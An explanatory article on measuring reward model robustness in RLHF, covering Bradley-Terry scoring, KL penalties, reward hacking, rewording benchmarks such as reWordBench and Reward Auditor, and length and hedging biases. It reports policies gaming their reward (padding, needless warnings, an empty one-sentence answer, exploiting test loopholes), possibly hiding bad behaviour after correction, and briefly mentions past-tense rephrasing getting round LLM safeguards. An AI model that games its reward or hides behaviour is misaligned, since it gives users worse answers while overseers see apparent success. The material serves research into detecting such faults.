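# Measuring how robust a reward model is: adversarial preference pairs and time to hacking

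## Reward models, preference pairs and reward hacking

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would like the answer. Developers of language models use it in place of human judges because training a chatbot by reinforcement learning requires scoring far more answers than people could read. They collect a limited set of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score all the other answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model being trained is called the policy. The starting model is the policy before reinforcement learning, usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate good example answers.

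A reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgment, and training a policy against it tends to exploit its errors. The policy can end up writing answers that score very high but that people find poor. A reward model is robust to the extent that it keeps ranking answers correctly during such training.

### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs. Each pair contains two answers to one prompt, and a person has marked one as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. To build their reward model, the OpenAI team took a language model they had already fine-tuned to write summaries, added a small output layer that produces one number, and trained the model to predict which summary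 in each pair the human had picked.

A formula has to connect the scores to the picks, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every item a hidden positive strength. The chance that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives the version in use today by writing each strength as e raised to a score s. The probability then depends only on the gap between the scores:

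P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If two answers score 1.2 and 0.2, the gap is 1, and the predicted probability that a person would choose the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second, in which case the next update pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

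Since only the gap enters the formula, scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction. A single score therefore has no meaning by itself, and comparing raw scores from two different reward models is meaningless too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared many reward models, so they shifted each one's scores to make the starting model's answers average zero.

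The loss has no term for truth or usefulness, so training strengthens whatever features of the text separate chosen answers from rejected ones. Length is a common one. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether their larger reward model scored the improved version higher. It did for 82.8% of the edits, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of human evaluators. This overall accuracy hid a weakness on edits that improved a summary by shortening it, where the model's figure was 62.6%, against 76.4% for humans.

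### Optimizing against the score

In RLHF the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting model's. Developers estimate it by sampling answers from the policy, taking the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for each answer to the starting model's, and averaging the results. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for diverging. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the starting model to give an answer, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 3.0, so with β at 0.1 that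 answer loses 0.3 points of reward.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text that the reward model saw in training. How much protection it adds is less clear. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner but did not measurably improve true quality at a given distance from the starting model. They cautioned that this result could be sensitive to their settings. Tests of a reward model should therefore report β, since a run with a heavy penalty may look healthy only because the policy stayed close to the starting model.

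Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimize against a reward model. The developer samples n answers to a prompt from the starting model, scores them all and keeps the highest, without changing any weights. There is no optimization when n is 1, and raising n increases it. The KL divergence has a formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues went as far as 60,000 samples and reached only about 10. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable change in reward, so they warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across the two methods.

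### What reward hacking looks like

In a hypothetical example of this failure, a company trains a policy to answer questions about household repairs, using a reward model trained on preference pairs that mostly favoured the more thorough answer. Every 100 training steps, the company records the proxy reward (the reward model's average score) and asks people to compare the policy's answers with the starting model's without knowing which is which.

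| Training step | Proxy reward | Share of comparisons in which people prefer the policy's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 200 | 1.6 | 66% |
| 300 | 2.2 | 58% |
| 400 | 2.7 | 43% |

For the first 200 steps, the answers become more complete, and proxy reward and true quality both rise. The policy then begins to restate the question, add excessive warnings and list unnecessary tools. Each addition raises the proxy reward but annoys readers. By step 400, people prefer the starting model, but the proxy reward has never fallen, so an engineer who watched only that measure would report a successful run. Reward hacking, also known in some papers as overoptimization, occurs when proxy reward rises while true quality stalls or falls.

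Real runs show the same pattern. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model with different KL penalties, then had people compare the policies' summaries with human-written reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Stronger optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), optimizing against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, whether or not true quality improves.

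Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones when both are scored the same way. A policy that hacks its reward model can score well on new prompts too, because the fault is in the reward model, so testing on new prompts won't expose the problem if the same reward model scores them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises researchers to check whether a policy also improves under independent tests. In robustness research, the independent measure is the gold reward, a stand-in for true quality that the policy never trains on. It can be human judgment, another language model acting as judge, or a larger reward model.

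### Why training finds the weak spots

Some of the disappointment comes from ordinary noise. Suppose that an answer's score equals its true quality plus an independent random error, and that both follow bell curves centered on zero with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 then has an expected true quality of only 1, because high scores are partly due to lucky errors. Gao and colleagues prove the general version of this result and conclude that this kind of noise shrinks the gain from optimization but never reverses it. Expected true quality still rises with the score, so a curve that turns downward must have another cause.

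They think the main cause is that the reward model fails on out-of-distribution answers, meaning answers unlike those it was trained on. They again use length as the example. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Beyond some length this stops being true, but the training pairs included no answers long enough to correct the error.

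As a policy trains, it moves away from answers like those the reward model was trained on. The reward model will overrate some of the new answers and underrate others. Reinforcement learning makes the overrated ones more common and the underrated ones rarer, then draws the next batch from the altered policy. As this repeats, errors that would cancel out across a random sample of answers accumulate. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy as ending up in regions of the output space that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score.

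More data of the same kind does not solve this problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences perfectly can only approximate them, and training finds the best approximation for one particular distribution of answers. The policy's answers typically match that distribution only at the first training step. After that, a different approximation would fit better, even with unlimited training pairs from the original distribution. Developers can collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and refit the reward model, as Stiennon and colleagues did during their project. Between refits, though, the policy trains against a fixed reward model, whose robustness determines how long training can safely continue.

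### Rewards from judges and from tests

Research on reward hacking draws on three common sources of reward, one of which is the learned reward model. Another is the judge model, a general-purpose language model that scores answers according to written instructions, often a rubric made for the individual prompt. Lambert gives the example of a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The rubric combines hard rules, such as listing exactly five distinct artifacts, with looser principles, such as using language that stimulates curiosity. Anyone can read these criteria, unlike the weights of a learned reward model. The scores still depend on how the judge applies them, and Wang and colleagues point out that a policy can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases.

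A programmed test runs code against unit tests or compares a final number with the known answer, so a policy cannot earn reward by appealing to a grader's taste. But the test checks only the result, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns the same reward as a sound derivation. A coding policy may also find a loophole in the test itself, and *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded runs in which this happened. A detector can often recognize the use of such a loophole in each answer, which lets researchers count hacks directly. Padding and flattery leave no such clear trace, so a study of a learned reward model has to infer hacking from a gap between proxy and gold reward. Findings about timing from coding runs therefore need some care when applied to learned reward models.

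### Choosing between two reward models

Held-out accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, is a weak guide to how much optimization the model will withstand. The held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so they test the model only on the kind of data it was trained on. Held-out performance may still carry some information. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that reward models with equal loss on held-out data would be equally robust, and found what they called weak evidence for it. But their reward models shared one design and learned from one source of labels, which makes them much easier to compare than models that differ in design or label source.

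Bukharin, Qian and colleagues wrote in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (April 2025) that the "only known reliable way" to quantify a reward model's robustness was to measure how long RLHF runs before reward hacking occurs. They noted that human evaluation of the policy is expensive and that small deteriorations easily go unnoticed. The method also requires training a policy, which in their experiments took about 12 hours on 16 data-center GPUs for a model of 8 billion parameters. They proposed attacking the reward model directly as a new way to evaluate it, although robustness is harder to define for a model that scores text than for one that classifies images.

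Measures of robustness fall into two families. One searches for adversarial preference pairs, which are deliberately produced pairs that the reward model and the gold reward rank in opposite orders. It reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield such a pair under a stated criterion and budget. The other trains a policy against the reward model and reports the time to hacking, which is the amount of optimization, in training steps or KL divergence, before hacking begins. The two could easily disagree, because an attack may find bizarre answers that no ordinary training run would reach and may miss a mild fault, such as padding, that a policy develops in training.

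## Why robustness is hard to define for models that score text

Much of the vocabulary of adversarial robustness comes from work on image classifiers, where the definition is simple. A classifier is robust on a photograph if no change to the pixels within a set small limit alters the label. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2026) gives 8/255 per pixel as an example of such a limit. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a pixel at 120 could move to any value between 112 and 128, which a person would barely notice. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after such a change, so any other label is an error.

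Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the general version as a search for the worst case:

worst-case change = maximum of d(f(x), f(x′)) over all x′ in C(x)

Here x is the original input, f is the model, C(x) is the set of permitted changed inputs, and d measures how far apart two outputs are. For a classifier, d is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. An attack that finds a damaging x′ in C(x) proves that the worst case is at least that bad. A certificate is a mathematical proof, covering all of C(x), that the worst case is no worse than a given limit.

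Rando and colleagues say that resisting attacks within a pixel limit is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Still, the limit gave researchers a shared test for comparing methods.

### Text has no small changes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can swap one token for another but cannot change a token by an arbitrarily small amount, so even the smallest possible edit may change the meaning drastically. Suppose someone changing a tap washer asks when to turn off the water, and the answer is "Turn off the water before you unscrew the tap." Replacing "Turn" with "Shut" leaves the advice intact, but replacing "before" with "after" would cause the person to flood the kitchen if they followed it.

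Each edit changes one word in nine, so counting changed words does not distinguish them. "Close the stopcock first, then take the tap apart" changes nearly every word but gives the same advice. A one-word limit would therefore allow the harmful edit and exclude the harmless rewrite. Schwinn and colleagues argue more generally that numerical norms and edit distance do not capture meaning, so researchers must rely on human judgment or another model.

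Gradients are less useful for the same reason. With an image, an attacker can use the gradient to adjust each pixel, and the result is still a valid image. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the gradient gives a direction in which to change those numbers. Following it usually leads to an embedding that matches no token, so the attacker has to choose a real token that lies roughly in that direction, then rescore the text to see whether the swap helped.

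Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tried both kinds of search on a small reward model for mathematics. Appending one freely optimized embedding to flawed solutions raised their average score substantially. Appending one real token raised it only from 0.237 to 0.289, and it took 100 tokens to reach 0.954.

Measuring distance between embeddings does not solve the problem either. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found that training reward models to withstand small shifts in the embeddings did not reliably protect them against attacks that insert a sentence. Most points near an embedding correspond to no text, and many easy edits move the embedding far from where it started.

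### A failure takes two answers and a verdict

Only the difference between two reward scores matters, so a single score can't be right or wrong by itself the way an image label can. If an edit raises a bad answer's score from 0.4 to 2.4, the reward model has made no ranking error unless the bad answer now scores higher than a better one. Bukharin and colleagues point out that an attack on a reward model therefore has to produce a preference pair, while an attack on a classifier needs only one misleading input.

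Measuring a reward model's robustness also requires an independent judgment of which answer is better, which the gold reward provides. This is unnecessary for images because the change is small enough that the correct label stays the same, but even a small change to text can change which answer is better.

The table shows a hypothetical reward model's scores for five answers to the question about the tap. A plumber gives each answer a gold reward of 1 if the advice is safe and 0 if following it would flood the kitchen.

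| Answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the water before you unscrew the tap. | 1.2 | 1 |
| Shut off the water before you unscrew the tap. | 0.7 | 1 |
| Turn off the water after you unscrew the tap. | 0.9 | 0 |
| Shut off the water after you unscrew the tap. | 0.4 | 0 |
| Turn off the water after you unscrew the tap. This is the safest method. | 1.5 | 0 |

Whether this reward model counts as robust depends on which of four definitions a researcher uses. In the formulas below, R(y) is the proxy reward for answer y and G(y) is the gold reward.

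### Stable under rewording

One definition requires that rewording an answer without changing its meaning leaves the score, or at least the ranking, as it was:

R(a) ≈ R(a′)

R(a) > R(b) exactly when R(a′) > R(b′)

Here a′ and b′ are rewordings of a and b. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on this idea, mainly compares rankings because few rewordings are perfectly neutral. Putting quotation marks around an answer keeps its meaning but makes it look odd, so a slightly lower score may be fair. But if both answers get quotation marks, their ranking should not change.

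In the example, replacing "Turn" with "Shut" lowers the scores of both the good answer and the bad answer by 0.5 points. The reward model fails the test on scores but passes the test on rankings, because the good answer scores higher than the bad one under both wordings (1.2 to 0.9 with "Turn", 0.7 to 0.4 with "Shut"). But the reworded good answer, at 0.7, scores below the original bad answer, at 0.9, and the ranking test doesn't compare those two. A policy in training may well produce both, and would then get a higher reward for the dangerous one.

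Stability is also too weak a requirement. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would meet it, and so would one that consistently put "after" above "before". Wu and colleagues treat sensitivity to edits that change the meaning as a separate, complementary question. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) excludes consistent errors by counting a failure only where the reward model ranked the original pair correctly.

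The same paper avoids measuring distance. It defines a change as meaning-preserving if the answers keep their substance and people still prefer the same one. People can still disagree about whether a rewrite qualifies. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o rewrote two replies to a user who said that getting drunk made them feel better. The better reply began "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down", and its rewrite began "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". The reward model reversed its ranking of the two replies, but the rewrite is breezier, and a reader might reasonably mark it down for that.

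### Resistant to edits of a bad answer

Another definition starts from a preference pair with chosen answer a and rejected answer b, and requires that no permitted edit lifts the rejected answer above the chosen one:

R(b′) ≤ R(a) for every permitted edit b′ of b

Tamber and colleagues use this rule for attacks that swap letters, words or tokens. In the example, adding "This is the safest method" raises the bad answer's score from 0.9 to 1.5, above the good answer's 1.2. The advice is as dangerous as before, so the reward model has clearly failed.

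It is hard to decide which edits should be permitted, because some improve the rejected answer. Changing "after" to "before" turns the bad answer into the good one. Specifying the main valve as well might make it better than the chosen answer, and a higher score would then be correct. If enough edits were permitted, even a perfect reward model would count as not robust. Researchers must either restrict the edits to ones that cannot repair the answer or have a judge check that the edited answer is still worse. The definition also covers only answers that an attacker can produce by editing the rejected one, whereas a policy can write a different bad answer.

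### No disagreement with the gold reward

The broadest definition drops edits altogether. It requires that there be no two answers for which

R(y₁) > R(y₂) while G(y₁) < G(y₂)

Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful when it finds such a pair, though some of their experiments use a stricter rule. In the example, this definition covers both failures: the reworded good answer that scores below the bad one, and the false assurance about safety. It doesn't require a measure of distance or a list of allowed changes.

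Under one strict definition, a reward model is robust if it never disagrees with the gold verdict on anything an attacker might write. Applying this definition requires a gold verdict on all such text. No realistic reward model would satisfy it, because a single mistake on held-out pairs already proves that a disagreement exists. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, which depends on the strength of the attack as well as on the reward model. The definition also gives every disagreement equal weight. Misjudging a near-tie between two good answers counts as much as preferring advice that would flood a kitchen, and an error on gibberish that no policy would write counts as much as a fault that appears in every training run.

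### Safe to optimize

The remaining definition concerns the outcome of training. It requires that optimizing against the reward model does not lower true quality:

average G of the trained policy ≥ average G of the starting model

Suppose the starting model gives the "before" and "after" answers equally often, for an average gold reward of 0.5. If the model never adds a remark about safety, training moves it towards the answer that scores 1.2, and the gold reward rises to 1. If it occasionally adds the remark, training can move it towards the answer that scores 1.5, and the gold reward falls to 0. The same reward model can therefore pass in one run and fail in another, so safety under optimization depends on both the reward model and the training recipe.

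This threshold comes from *Correlated Proxies* (2024). *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, calling a proxy hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than a reference policy. The proxy must also correlate with true reward to begin with, because optimizing an unrelated score would be expected to give bad results.

The threshold is lenient. In the household-repair run described earlier, people preferred the policy in 66% of comparisons at step 200 but only 58% at step 300. If the rule were applied at each step, step 300 would not count as hacking, because people still preferred the policy to the starting model.

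Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set a much stricter standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable only if no change of policy can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. They prove that, across all stochastic policies, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those for which one of the two rewards is constant.

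A proxy that ranks all individual answers correctly can still fail this test, because a policy is a mixture of answers. Take three answers with true rewards of 0, 1 and 10 and proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3. A policy that gives the worst and the best answer equally often averages 5 in true reward and 1.5 in proxy reward. Switching to the middle answer every time raises the proxy average to 2 but cuts the true average to 1. The test considers switches between any two policies, however, while an actual optimization run visits only a limited number. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies, some imperfect proxies are unhackable.

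Experiments by Tiwari and colleagues show that a reward model can be robust by some definitions and not by others. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. Rewording barely changed the scores of one such model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with average changes between −0.01 and −0.03. The token attack also failed to raise its average score on held-out problems, which was 0.245 with 100 optimized tokens and 0.287 without them. But when the team trained a policy against the model, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

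The scoring rule explains both results. The team scored each solution by its weakest step, so added tokens could not make up for a flawed step, but a solution with no mathematics had no flawed step to lower its score. The fall in accuracy is weak evidence, because the policy was small and the competition problems were probably too hard for it from the start. The collapse into a single empty sentence is hard to dispute. A sensitivity test might have given some warning, since removing the question lowered the reward model's average score by only 0.07.

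### The call for simpler problems

Rando and colleagues argue that all adversarial research on language models faces such difficulties. They say that even the problem of attacks that change an image's pixels within a set limit remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that researchers have moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. A "harmful" output has no formal definition, and attackers may usually submit any text they like. Automated searches for attacks tend to produce gibberish, and human experts still find better ones. Researchers rely on judge models to evaluate the results, but these are less reliable than people, and attackers can fool them.

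They warn that a filter that resembles the judge may look nearly perfect in tests without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. Likewise, a gold reward trained on similar data to the reward model under test will probably share some of its errors, and those errors will not show up as disagreements between the two.

They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding, rather than evidence of an immediate danger, work on narrow, formally defined problems. Schwinn and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They object that current tests mix up robustness with the question of what a model should do. For instance, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, even for models whose developers never trained them to avoid it.

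One proposed alternative is a test set about a single easily detected behavior, such as the use of slurs. Another is a model trained to withhold a secret key unless it receives a hidden trigger. With such a model, researchers know beforehand that a successful attack exists, and they don't need a judge to recognize it.

Schwinn and colleagues concede that narrow tests can mislead. Image classifiers that did well against attacks with limited pixel changes failed when attackers changed the colors. Rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense got past the safeguards of most leading language models. People discovered this weakness after automated attacks had missed it.

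Tamber and colleagues answer that text scoring already offers the well-defined problem that others are looking for, with "crisp, testable failure conditions". A model fails if a rejected answer outscores a chosen one after an attack, so nobody has to decide what counts as harmful.

This is most convincing when the edit cannot improve the answer. In one of their tests, they insert an unrelated sentence into a chosen answer and count any rise in the score as a failure. For example, a sentence about medieval shipping cannot improve advice about a tap, so no judge is needed to compare the two versions. Their word-swap attacks are less convincing because the success rule assumes that the edited answer is still worse than the chosen one, even after as many as 512 steps. That assumption is safe when the edits scramble letters, but less safe when a language model proposes plausible replacement words.

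Knowing whether a reward model fails on individual pairs does not establish how robust it is overall. Tamber and colleagues found that a small attack budget can make a model look more robust than it is. Their framing solves much of the problem of recognizing a failure, but it leaves open which failures to test for and how hard to search for them.

### Does a reward model have to be right everywhere?

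Researchers also disagree about whether RLHF needs worst-case robustness. Some argue that it does because training is itself a search for exploits. Tamber and colleagues describe the policy as an adversary that adapts to the reward model.

A rare scoring error can matter a great deal under the penalized objective used in RLHF. The exact optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an exploit that scores one point more than all the others, and β is 0.1. The exploit's weight grows by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and its share of answers rises from 0.1% to about 96%. A spot check of 100 answers from the starting model would miss the exploit about nine times out of ten.

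Other alignment researchers reply that RLHF does not require worst-case robustness. They argue that a reward model only has to be right about the answers the current policy produces, as long as people keep supplying fresh judgments. An exploit becomes easier to see as it spreads. Once it appears in a fifth of all answers, a spot check of 100 will contain about 20 examples. People mark them down, and developers refit the reward model before continuing training.

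Under this view, a less robust reward model needs more human labels, though proponents expect that need to shrink as more capable models learn from fewer examples. The KL penalty helps by keeping the policy from moving too far between refits. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues does not rule out this approach, and they suggest studying when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimization.

Defenders of worst-case robustness doubt that the corrections will arrive in time, because a policy may exploit a fault before people have supplied enough judgments. If each variant of an exploit needs its own correction, developers might as well have people score the policy's answers directly. A policy rewarded for bad behavior, even briefly, may also respond to later corrections by hiding that behavior instead of stopping it. Both sides accept that fresh feedback cannot help with an exploit that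 also fools the people giving the feedback.

Neither side claims that a reward model must score every possible string correctly. They disagree about how quickly a policy finds new faults and how many human judgments are needed to repair them, both of which are empirical questions. Training a policy against a fixed reward model shows how soon new judgments would be needed, but not how many the repair would take.

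## Testing with rewrites that should not change the ranking

A tester can look for a reward model's faults without training a policy or collecting new human judgments. The tester takes preference pairs that people have already labelled, applies a fixed change to both answers, such as putting them in quotation marks, and scores them again. The change should not affect which answer is better, so the old labels still apply. The tester then compares the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly before and after the change.

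Small losses of style matter little when both answers are rewritten and only their ranking is compared, because the losses should affect both about equally. *DynaCF* (2026) instead rewrites only the chosen answer, then records how far the gap between the two scores moves and how often the ranking flips. This would catch the fault in the tap example, where the reworded good answer scored 0.7 and the original bad answer 0.9. But the rewrite has to preserve quality, because any loss would affect only the chosen answer.

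### reWordBench

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by applying 28 changes to RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of 2,985 labelled pairs. Even if every change applied to every pair, a full test would need only about 167,000 scores. The changes fall into three groups:

| Group | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: fixed templates | 9 | Add a space on each side of every punctuation mark |
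| Naturalistic: paraphrases and everyday noise | 10 | "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" becomes "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea" |
| Domain-targeted: code, mathematics or safety | 9 | Shorten the variable names in a Python program without altering what it does |

They tested ten reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Seven output a score, and three are language models that compare two answers and pick the better one.

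In every mathematical pair in RewardBench, the chosen answer puts its final result in a box and the rejected answer puts it under a heading, so a reward model could identify the chosen answer from the layout alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from above 95% to 73%.

The swap changes the two answers differently, so it tests one suspected shortcut. Two changes to Python code show how much this difference matters. Adding the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs left the same Skywork model's accuracy at 93%, but putting "# bad" in the correct program and "# good" in the faulty one lowered it to 22%. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so the labels saying which program was correct were still right.

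Less adversarial changes also lowered the Skywork model's accuracy. Paraphrasing cut it from 91% to 75%. Replacing letters with near-identical characters from other alphabets cut it from 90% to 59%, though a policy is much less likely to write text like that than to paraphrase.

The scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes, so a developer choosing from the leaderboard could easily pick the wrong model.

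In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in their own conventionally trained reward model. reWordBench had not yet come out, so they wrote to its creators and rebuilt it with 23 changes. The model averaged 80.6% on RewardBench and 60.0% on the rebuilt version.

### How to read a drop in accuracy

Wu and colleagues also trained a standard reward model and broke its results down by category. The last column below, which they do not report, divides the drop in accuracy by how far the model's original accuracy was above the 50% expected from guessing.

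| Category | Original pairs | Changed pairs | Drop (points) | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 | 35% |
| Chat Hard (subtler conversations) | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 80% |
| Safety (refusing when appropriate) | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 27% |
| Reasoning (code and mathematics) | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 | 57% |

Wu and colleagues measure robustness by the drop in points, calculated before rounding. By that measure, the model looks almost equally robust on Chat and Chat Hard. But it still ranks most of the changed Chat pairs correctly, while it does little better than chance on the changed Chat Hard pairs.

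The safety category shows that comparing two models by their drop in accuracy can mislead. The standard model correctly ranks about 84.6% of the original safety pairs and 75.3% of the changed ones. A second model, trained with a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently, ranks 78.9% and 73.1% correctly. Its accuracy drops by 5.8 points instead of 9.2, so it looks more robust, but it is less accurate on both sets of pairs.

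A reward model may lose less accuracy partly because its accuracy was lower to begin with. A model that guesses at random scores 50% before and after any change, so its drop is zero, the best possible result. One of the ten public models, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, came close to this on mathematics. Swapping the answer formats lowered its accuracy by only two points because it started at 55%.

Wu and colleagues therefore recommend reading the drop alongside accuracy on the changed pairs. In the other three categories, the model trained with the penalty had a smaller drop and higher accuracy than the standard model. Its advantage also held for other kinds of rewrite, though it had seen only paraphrases in training. On Chat, its average drop across all the other changes was 8.3 points, compared with 15.9 for the standard model.

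Comparing accuracy before and after a change can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a reward model ranks 900 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and a change turns 120 correct rankings wrong and 40 wrong rankings right. Accuracy falls by only 8 points, although 160 rankings have changed. Rankings must also have changed in both directions for QRM-Llama3.1-8B, whose accuracy rose from 71% to 83% when the team appended empty phrases such as "and true is true". That increase is not evidence of robustness, so a tester should count the changes in each direction.

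### Reward Auditor: testing for lost confidence

A change can narrow the gap between two answers' scores without reversing their ranking. If the gap shrinks from 2.0 to 0.2, the Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers the chosen answer falls from 0.88 to 0.55. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats this probability as the reward model's confidence and tests whether a given type of change systematically lowers it.

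For each pair, the drop in confidence is the confidence before the change minus the confidence after it. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops, and it describes how serious the loss of confidence is.

They then check whether the loss could be due to chance. If the change had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. They flip the signs at random many times, each time recalculating the test statistic (the average divided by its standard error). If c out of B random versions give a result at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). For example, if 4 out of 999 versions do, the p-value is 0.005. The differences often did not follow a bell curve, and this method doesn't assume that they do.

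A model fails only if the p-value is small and the effect size exceeds a margin, which the user has to choose because there is no natural default. The margin is needed because, with 10,000 pairs, an average loss of 0.006 with a standard deviation of 0.2 would be statistically significant but too small to matter.

Testing many changes also makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. Zang and colleagues use a correction that limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the failures they report.

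One audit tested 26 reward models on preference pairs from RM-Bench, a benchmark covering chat, mathematics, code and safety. It applied ten changes that should not affect the ranking. Five alter the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or a stray web link. The other five alter the answers: synonyms, extra length, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with a longer, formatted layout.

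By the paper's count, 21 of the 26 models failed on chat. Changes to the answers did more harm than changes to the prompts. Translation had an effect size above 0.4 for 16 models, while emphasizing the user's instructions with quotation marks and similar formatting did not reach that level for any model. The models were more robust on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

The translation result is hard to interpret. If someone asks a question in English and gets two answers in a language they read poorly, the better answer loses some of its advantage, so a drop in the reward model's confidence may be correct. This problem mainly affects tests that measure confidence rather than compare rankings.

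A reward model can pass one test of this kind and still fail another. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 showed no significant drop on chat under any of the ten changes, but in reWordBench, paraphrasing cut its accuracy from 83% to 68%. The results don't contradict each other, because the two tests used different pairs and rewrites, but a developer who ran only the first test would have missed the weakness.

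Zang and colleagues also checked whether the audit results mattered for policies trained against the reward models. For each of ten audited reward models, they trained one policy on clean text and one on text with the same kinds of changes. GPT-5 then compared the two policies. When a reward model had a higher risk in the audit, the policy trained on changed text tended to do worse against the one trained on clean text, with a rank correlation of −0.881 between risk and performance.

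That is a strong relationship, but the team deliberately picked five low-risk and five high-risk models, and leaving out medium-risk models tends to inflate a correlation. The experiment measured the harm from noisy training text, not how soon a policy starts to hack its reward.

### Biases that remain in current reward models

General-purpose rewrites can show that a reward model is fragile without showing which feature misleads it. A more targeted test varies one suspected feature at a time. RM-Bench does this for style by giving each answer in three versions, from concise to long and heavily formatted. In its Easy pairs the chosen answer has the more elaborate style, and in its Hard pairs the rejected answer does.

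One reward model in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) ranked 87.6% of the Easy pairs correctly but only 42.0% of the Hard ones. In a single run, a correction aimed only at length reversed this bias, and the model then ranked 46.3% of the Easy pairs and 72.0% of the Hard ones correctly.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found the same overcorrection in published models. They tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. On school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length (about 170 to 180 words on average), and then with a correct one padded to about 480 words. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, penalized the padded answers and sometimes scored them below the shorter wrong ones.

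Accuracy fell more, by an average of 22.6%, when the team put a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is") before the correct answer. The direct answer in these pairs was wrong, so even a reasonable preference for directness doesn't justify ranking it higher. A policy trained against such a reward model would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

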